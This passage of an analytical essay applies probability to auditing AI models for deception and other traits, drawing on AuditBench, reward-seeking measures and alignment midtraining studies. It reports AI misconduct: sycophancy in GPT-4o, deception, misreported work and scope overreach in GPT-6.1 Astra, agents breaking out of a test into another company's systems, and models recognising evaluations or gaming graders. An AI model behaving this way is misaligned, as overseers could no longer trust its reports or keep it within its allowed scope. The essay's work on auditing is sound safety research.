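Pr(trait | clean) = 0.25π / [0.25π + 0.95(1 − π)]

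A theory of the training recipe can give the developer a value for π, because the share of runs with a trait is a reasonable starting estimate of the probability that a single run has it. If that share is 20%, the probability that the model has the trait after a clean audit result is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.76), or about 6%. If the share is 2%, the probability after the same result is about 0.5%.

| Probability before the audit | After a clean result | After an alarm |
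|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21% | 94% |
| 20% | 6% | 79% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 23% |

Two developers with identical audit results should therefore draw different conclusions if their recipes differ. The difference is just as large after an alarm. If the starting probability is 20%, about four in five alarms are genuine, compared with about one in four if it is 2%. The audit replaces some of the prediction, but interpreting its result still requires some estimate of how common the trait was in the population to begin with.

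An audit can avoid relying on what the recipe's other runs are like if it finds direct evidence about this model. For example, if auditors find a log in which the model deletes a file and then denies it, they know the model can deceive users, even if the other runs never do. A clean result isn't direct evidence of this kind, and it counts in the model's favour only to the extent that the audit would have caught a bad model.

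The detection rate is therefore crucial. In an earlier example, a developer had reason to withhold its model whenever the probability of deception was above about 9%. If that probability is 20% before the audit, a clean result from an audit with a 75% detection rate lowers it to 6%, which justifies release. A clean result would not justify release unless the detection rate were above 62%.

The best tool in *AuditBench* succeeded 58.0% of the time. At that detection rate, and still assuming that the audit clears 95% of models without the trait, a model that passes has about a 10% chance of having the trait, which is just too high for release. On the hardest models, the auditor averaged 22.2%. At that rate, a model that passes has a 17% chance of having the trait, barely lower than before the audit.

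This comparison is only rough. Checking for deception alone is easier than identifying an unknown behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues also did not measure how often an audit correctly finds nothing in a model with no planted behaviour. All 56 models had one, and the agent had to name ten suspected behaviours every time, so it could not have reported that a model had none.

Repeating an audit adds less evidence than an independent audit would, because audits of the same model tend to miss the same things. If each audit had an independent 75% chance of catching a bad model, two clean results would reduce a 20% probability that the model is bad to under 2%. Using only chat, Sheshadri and colleagues' agent found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but it found scepticism of AI regulation in only 1 of 16 audits of one model trained to have it. More chat audits of that model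 would mostly have missed it too. Switching to text continuations raised the success rate to 15 in 16, so a developer gains more from a different kind of audit than from another of the same kind.

### Detection rates come from other models

A detection rate of 75% is also a population-level claim. It describes how often an audit catches the trait across many models that have it, but the developer wants to know whether the audit would have caught it in its own model. Researchers have to estimate the rate from other models that they already know have the trait, because the developer does not know whether its own model has it.

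Even if those other models were a perfect match, there would rarely be enough of them to estimate the audit's detection rate precisely. Suppose an audit catches 15 of 20 models with a planted trait. The estimated detection rate is 75%, with a 95% interval from about 53% to 89%. If the probability that the model has the trait was 20% before the audit, a clean result lowers it to between 3% and 11%, which could be above or below the 9% threshold.

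The match is also far from perfect. The main results of *AuditBench* come from 56 models fine-tuned from one base, Llama 3.3 70B, so these models share whatever made that base easy or hard to audit. The effective sample size for judging how audits would work on another company's model could therefore be close to one. Sheshadri and colleagues say they do not know which of their training methods best represents future frontier models, so a developer has no good way to choose between 51.3% and 22.2%, or some rate outside that range. This is the reference class problem again, applied to audits instead of training runs. The reference class also includes the auditor, since what an automated auditor draws out of a model can depend on the context the auditor receives, according to *Audit tools of the trade* (2026).

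Some audits produce a score instead of a verdict, and a score needs a scale. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, measured how far a model does what it believes its grader rewards, even against the wishes of its users or developers. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set of documents, the graders preferred one coding style and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The other set reversed the two preferences. The score is the difference between the copies:

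grader gap = (use of the style when the grader prefers it and the leadership opposes it) − (use of the style when the grader opposes it and the leadership prefers it)

A model that always follows the grader scores 100 points, and one that ignores both preferences scores 0. Nobody knows how reward-seeking an ordinary model is, so Højmark and colleagues checked the score on models whose dispositions they or others had shaped. One test used a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit its rewards. That version scored 86, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

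These results suggest that the measure works, but a developer whose model scored 50 would need scores from many other models, and some knowledge of how those models behaved later, to tell whether 50 was a cause for concern. Højmark and colleagues add that a strongly reward-seeking model may do well on alignment tests because it gives graders what they want, in which case a good score would not distinguish it from an aligned model.

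### A trait that OpenAI missed and one that it caught

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began to withdraw it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had done well in its standard evaluations and that users in a small-scale comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results. None of the tests it used to make that decision measured sycophancy.

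Users noticed the sycophancy in ordinary conversations almost at once, so it was neither rare nor well hidden. A few hundred suitable prompts would probably have exposed it. The rule of three and the limits of forecasting had nothing to do with this failure. OpenAI could easily have measured the trait but did not, even though researchers already knew that language models tend to be sycophantic.

OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because internal tests caught its faults before the planned October release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission to carry out. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes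 turned to outside tools even when this could be unsafe. It had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance persistence against staying within limits.

In this case, OpenAI knew what to look for because earlier in 2026 its agents had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the predecessor, describes a new evaluation that drew on this incident. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked unauthorised targets in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. The true rate for GPT-6 Astra could still be above zero, by an amount that depends on the number of trials. After 100 trials with no such attacks, for example, it could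 still be 3%.

That clean score also applied only to GPT-6 Astra. The same month, OpenAI was holding back the next version because it exceeded its scope. An audit result does not carry over to a successor, so a developer that relies on audits has to repeat them for every update.

The two cases cannot show how often audits succeed. Outsiders learn that an audit missed a trait when users notice it, and that an audit caught one when the company chooses to announce it. If the auditors and the users both missed a trait, outsiders would not know that the audit had failed.

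Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI intended to keep the same base model, look for the cause of the behavior and train further. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) covers the November release of a new version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report, in which GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of a similar fault. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising evaluations. thezvi argues that steady scores are bad news in that case, because the same score is weaker evidence of good behaviour when the model can more often tell that it is being tested.

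## What are population-level predictions still good for?

A developer has to choose a recipe before it has a model to audit, so at that stage it can rely only on claims about what the recipe tends to produce. Such claims also matter to anyone responsible for many models at once, such as a regulator.

### Choosing a recipe

Suppose one recipe yields deceptive models in 20% of runs, and an equally capable one does so in 5%. A developer that will train only once should still use the second, because this lowers its chance of getting a deceptive model from 20% to 5%. If each recipe were run once, independently, the safer recipe would give the worse model 4% of the time (0.05 × 0.8) and the better model 19% of the time (0.95 × 0.2). In the other 77% of cases, the choice would make no difference.

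For a trait that varies by degree, the recipe with the better average can be the worse choice. Suppose a developer wants a model that refuses at least half of all harmful requests. Across training runs, recipe A averages a 70% refusal rate with a standard deviation of 10 points, and recipe B averages 75% with a standard deviation of 20. If the rates follow a bell curve, 2% of A's runs miss the 50% target, compared with 11% of B's. A developer who can train only one model should prefer A.

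### Two tests of alignment midtraining

Alignment midtraining is one change that developers are considering making to their training recipe. Between pretraining and post-training, they train the model on documents about how AI systems should behave. Post-training can't demonstrate good behaviour in every situation, so developers hope these documents will influence what the model does in the situations it doesn't cover.

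OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a post from March 2026, builds on an earlier study by Tice and colleagues. In that study, models midtrained on accounts of well-behaved AI chose the aligned answer to multiple-choice questions about 75% of the time, while models midtrained on accounts of misbehaving AI did so about 60% of the time. OpenAI tested whether the effect would persist in a training process more like its own. It made three versions of one pretrained model about the size of its o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 documents in which an AI takes the aligned action, another on the same number in which an AI takes the misaligned action, and the third on neither set. All three then went through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning, without any safety training.

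On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three versions ranked as expected, though the gaps between them were smaller than in the earlier study. In conversation, the two midtrained versions scored about the same on most tests. On one benchmark, the version trained on documents about misbehaving AI did better than the one trained on documents about good behaviour. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

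These findings rest on three runs, one for each condition. All three started from the same pretrained model, so differences between bases can't explain the results, but chance in the later stages can. In Chang and colleagues' refusal study, post-training alone gave compliance rates a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. With that much variation, two models trained with the same recipe would differ by up to about 6 points 95% of the time. If OpenAI's scores vary as much, chance could easily have hidden a real improvement of 3 points, and it could also explain the odd result on the one benchmark. The post is good evidence against a large effect on agents built from this base with these documents, but weak evidence about a modest effect.

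*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) studied models with up to 110 billion weights in an invented job, assigning crews to trading voyages. The model can follow a charter, which gives priority to qualified crews that have had less work, or hire the cheapest crew. The midtraining documents described dispatchers with one of these two motives. The team then fine-tuned each model on 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same crew, so the examples didn't show which motive was right.

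After midtraining on 190 million tokens about the charter, the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, followed the charter in 90% of new cases where the motives conflict, compared with 37% for a control model midtrained on unrelated text. Midtraining can therefore influence how a model resolves ambiguous data. But when the team replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) with ones in which the dispatcher ignores the charter to save money, the figure fell from 90% to 13%.

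Baines and colleagues trained one model for most combinations of settings. They scored each on about 3,000 decisions, which measures that model to within about two points but doesn't show how another seed would have turned out. Their main finding, that the 2% of conflicting examples reduced charter-following, still has support from many runs. The full results table allows 13 comparisons between charter-trained models with at least 12 billion weights, and charter-following fell in every one, by between 11 and 77 points. Chance is unlikely to explain a drop in all 13, though the size of each drop is uncertain.

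The evidence for the opposite case is weaker. When 2% of the examples favoured the charter, the share of cases in which GLM-4.5-Air midtrained on profit chose the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%. Baines and colleagues call this a reversal, but the model still chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than it followed the charter (38%).

A related method has had better results. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), models fine-tuned on risky advice had an average misalignment rate of 0.49 on similar questions and 0.41 on other subjects. With one version of the paper's midtraining method, the rates were 0.21 and 0.17. An existing method, which asks for the bad behaviour in the training prompts so that the model doesn't adopt it generally, did better on similar questions and about equally well on other subjects.

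A developer can use such results, but the share of runs with a trait depends on the whole recipe, and a form of midtraining that works with one kind of post-training may fail with another. In one test, Baines and colleagues replaced fine-tuning with reinforcement learning in which the model did not reason in writing first, and the midtrained model's advantage over the control was only 8%.

The other caution is that these studies measure how often a model misbehaves, not what share of runs produce a misbehaving model. If 20% of runs with one recipe and 5% with another produced a model with some yes-or-no trait, a researcher would need about 75 runs of each recipe to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. One run per condition can reveal a large change in an average, but very little about how often a recipe produces a misbehaving model.

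### Deciding what to audit for

Auditors can use findings about other models to decide where to look. Baines and colleagues compared the two charter-trained versions of GLM-4.5-Air, one fine-tuned on purely ambiguous examples and the other on the mixture with 2% conflicting ones. In conversation, the two did about equally well on a multiple-choice quiz with 14 questions on each of the charter's seven clauses, recited its rules about equally often when asked how they would pick a crew, and expressed about the same preference for rules over profit. The difference appeared only when they had to assign crews.

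An auditor who knows this will have a model do the job itself as well as asking about its principles. This advice is useful even if the auditor's model was trained with a very different recipe. If the advice is irrelevant, the auditor loses some time but doesn't draw a false conclusion about the model.

Estimates of how common traits are can also help auditors decide what to look for when time is limited. Suppose they can do only one search. Trait A occurs in 30% of runs, and a search detects it in half of the runs that have it. Trait B occurs in 2% of runs, and a search detects it in 90% of the runs that have it. A search for A will succeed 15% of the time and a search for B 1.8%, so if the traits are equally harmful, the auditors should look for A. But if B would do fifty times as much damage, a search for B prevents six times as much harm on average (0.018 × 50 = 0.9, compared with 0.15).

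If a trait appears in nearly every run, the developer should change the recipe before doing an extensive audit. Audits are most informative for traits that appear in a moderate share of runs, because population-level predictions leave those most uncertain.

### Judging an industry

A regulator is in a position more like that of the owner of a thousand runs than that of a single developer. Suppose ten developers each train one model, the runs are independent, and each has a 20% chance of producing a deceptive model. The chance that at least one of the ten is deceptive is:

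1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

The regulator can be fairly confident that at least one of the ten models is deceptive without knowing whose it is. That may justify a rule that applies to all ten, such as compulsory audits. The chance that at least one model has the trait is still 40% if the trait occurs in 5% of runs, and 10% if it occurs in 1%, so even a rare trait deserves attention when many companies train models. The same calculation applies to one developer that trains ten generations of models, each from a new run.

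Compulsory audits would reduce the danger but not remove it. Suppose audits detect 75% of deceptive models, as in an earlier example. Each developer then has a 5% chance (0.2 × 0.25) of having a deceptive model that passes, and the chance that at least one of the ten developers has such a model is still 40%.

The 89% figure depends heavily on the models being independent. If the ten companies built their products on only four bases, and the trait depended entirely on the base, the chance would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. Companies also use similar data and methods, so a flaw in what they share could affect them all. Suppose researchers think the industry's common method is equally likely to produce deceptive models in none of its runs or in 40% of them. Each model still has a 20% chance of being deceptive, but the chance that at least one of the ten is deceptive falls to about 50%, because there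 is a 50% chance that the method never produces deceptive models. If it does produce them, the regulator should expect four. Shared methods therefore make it less likely that any model is deceptive, but more likely that several are.

### Claims about every run

A claim that holds for every run of a recipe holds for the developer's run too. Some claims of this kind are true by construction. For example, a model whose architecture limits it to 1,000 tokens at a time, with no other memory, can't respond to a word it read 5,000 tokens earlier, whatever its seed, but nobody has proved anything comparable about deception.

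Researchers more often observe that a trait is absent from every run they have tried. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, used the grammar task described earlier, in which two rules for forming questions fit all the training examples. They trained models on two datasets with no nested sentences (those with a clause between the subject and its verb). On both datasets, none of the 50 seeds produced a model that learned the correct rule.

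This is much stronger evidence than agreement among three or four runs, but it is not proof. By the rule of three, if a trait appears in none of 50 runs, its true frequency could still be as high as about 6%. For a developer considering a single run, a 6% chance of a dangerous trait may be far too high. Ruling out a frequency above 1% would take about 300 runs without the trait.

A theory that explains the observation could justify more confidence. Qin and colleagues argue that without nested sentences, a model can link subjects to verbs by looking at nearby words, so it has no need to learn sentence structure. If that is right, runs with new seeds should fail to learn the correct rule for the same reason. Training on many nested sentences made models much more likely to learn the correct rule, but some runs still did not. If safety traits behave this way, a developer may find it easier to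 prevent a trait in every run, by removing whatever the model needs to learn it, than to produce one in every run. However, these were small models with a vocabulary of 72 words, and a model trained on a frontier corpus has many more ways to learn any disposition.

### Retraining after a failed audit

If a model fails an audit, the developer can train another. If a recipe produces the trait in a fifth of runs, and the earlier audit detects it 75% of the time, a model that fails has a 79% chance of having the trait. A new, independent run has a 20% chance before it is audited, and a 6% chance if it passes. The first model's failure doesn't change the new model's chances, as long as the developer knows how often the recipe produces the trait.

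In practice, the developer doesn't know this, and the failure suggests that the recipe is worse than the developer thought. Suppose the developer initially considers frequencies of 1% and 39% equally likely. A failure is much more likely at 39%, so one failure raises the probability of that frequency from 50% to 85%. The next run then has a 33% chance of having the trait before its audit and a 12% chance after a clean result, which is still above the earlier example's 9% threshold for release.

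Repeating only post-training may not help. If the trait depends entirely on the base model, the second model has a 79% chance of having it before testing, and a clean result lowers that only to 50%. If the trait depends entirely on post-training, repeating that stage is as good as a full rerun. A developer that doesn't know which stage produces the trait can't tell how much repeating post-training would help.

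The same calculation shows that passing an audit can be weak evidence if the developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes. Suppose the first audit fails and the adjustments never affect the trait, but each new audit independently has a 75% chance of catching it. A model with the trait has a 92% chance of passing at least one of the next nine audits, and a model without it will almost certainly pass one. An outsider who hears only that the model eventually passed should still put the probability of the trait at about 78%, almost the same as after the first failure.

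It could be worse, because adjustments can make a model better at one test without improving its behaviour elsewhere, as Chen and colleagues found. A developer can protect itself by reserving one audit for the final candidate and using it only once. If the model fails that audit and the developer changes it in response, the developer needs another unused audit.

Adjustment does work if the developer finds the cause and removes it, because the new recipe may produce the trait much less often. A new seed is a better remedy when the same recipe can produce either outcome. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, models usually learned whichever rule dominated the data, so another seed would seldom have changed the result. When the data mixed evidence for both rules, models trained with different seeds learned different rules.

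### Estimating the spread from one run

All these uses require some idea of how much runs differ. A developer with only one frontier run can't compare runs, but it does have the checkpoints saved during training. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such checkpoints can stand in for repeated runs.

The team trained 20 models with a billion weights each. Ten differed only in their starting weights and ten only in the order of their data. For each benchmark, the team measured how far the final scores varied between runs, and compared this with how much the score moved between the last checkpoints of one run. If *mᵢ* is the score at checkpoint *i* and m̄ is the average of the last *n* checkpoints, the checkpoint noise is:

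√[ Σ(*mᵢ* − m̄)² / (*n* − 1) ] / m̄

Benchmarks whose scores were noisier across checkpoints also varied more between runs. A straight line accounted for 82% of the variation across benchmarks (R²) when runs had different starting weights, and 86% when they had different data orders. The developer can use this method without further training. In a separate check on a 7B model, 20 checkpoints gave a good estimate of the noise for most benchmarks.

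A high R² means that the two kinds of noise rise and fall together, but they could still differ in size. To estimate the spread between runs from checkpoint noise, a developer would have to work out the conversion on models small enough to train repeatedly, then assume it holds for the large one. Heineman and colleagues tested only knowledge, mathematics and programming, not refusals or honesty.

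The method could fail completely for a trait on which runs fall into two clusters. A few more training steps probably change a benchmark score in much the same way as a new seed, by altering the model's answers to questions where two answers are almost equally likely. But if a run has settled into one of two clusters, its late checkpoints will all be in that cluster. Suppose 80% of runs end with a score of 100% and the rest with 0%. The standard deviation between runs is then 40 points, while the last checkpoints of any one run may differ by less than a point.

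Qin and colleagues measured how much each run's accuracy on unfamiliar sentences changed between checkpoints, which were 2,000 steps apart. In the steady runs, the final model consistently followed one of the two rules, so its accuracy was either 100% or 0%. With mixed data, some steady runs of the same recipe ended at 100% and others at 0%. Other runs swung back and forth between the rules. Large swings are therefore a useful warning that training could produce either behaviour, but a steady run gives no assurance that the next one would behave the same way.

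### Small replicas and earlier generations

A developer can also train a small version of its recipe many times, which works fairly well for choosing between recipes. Heineman and colleagues compared models trained on 25 different corpora. On the average of 30 benchmarks, the better of two corpora at 150 million weights was also better at a billion 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

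The result depended on the measure. On a set of mathematics problems that small models can hardly solve, comparing the models' correct answers gave the right result only 51% of the time. Comparing the probability they gave to the correct answer raised this to 90%. Researchers who study a dangerous behaviour in small models could likewise measure the probability of a harmful answer before the models are capable enough to produce one regularly.

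Small replicas are less reliable guides to the spread between runs, and can understate or overstate it. In the grammar experiments of Zhao and colleagues, a split appeared in larger models but not in the small ones. With Qwen2.5, the mixture with 10% exam questions split the models with half a billion weights, but all the models with 1.5 billion scored around the guessing level or above.

A small model may also fail to respond to a change in the recipe. After 50 million tokens of midtraining on the charter, Baines and colleagues' 4B model followed the charter in 12% of conflicts, about as often as its control. The 12B model did so in 65%, compared with 22% for its control. A developer that tested this midtraining only on the 4B model would have wrongly rejected it. Training replicas at several sizes, with enough seeds at each size to show clusters, would at least reveal whether the spread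 changes with size.

Earlier generations of a developer's own models match the new one better in size and method, but each is a single run of a different recipe. The variance between them combines the effect of the recipe changes with chance:

Var(generations) = Var(recipe averages) + σ²

If the generations are independent, the spread between them gives a very rough ceiling for σ, the standard deviation between runs of one recipe. For example, if the refusal rates of five generations have a standard deviation of 5 points, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 3 to 14 points.

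The generations may not be independent either. Developers reuse data and train new models on the outputs of old ones, as happened with OpenAI's goblins. This can make successive models more alike than models from separate runs would be. Even five generations of honest models would be weak evidence about the first model that can understand it is in training.
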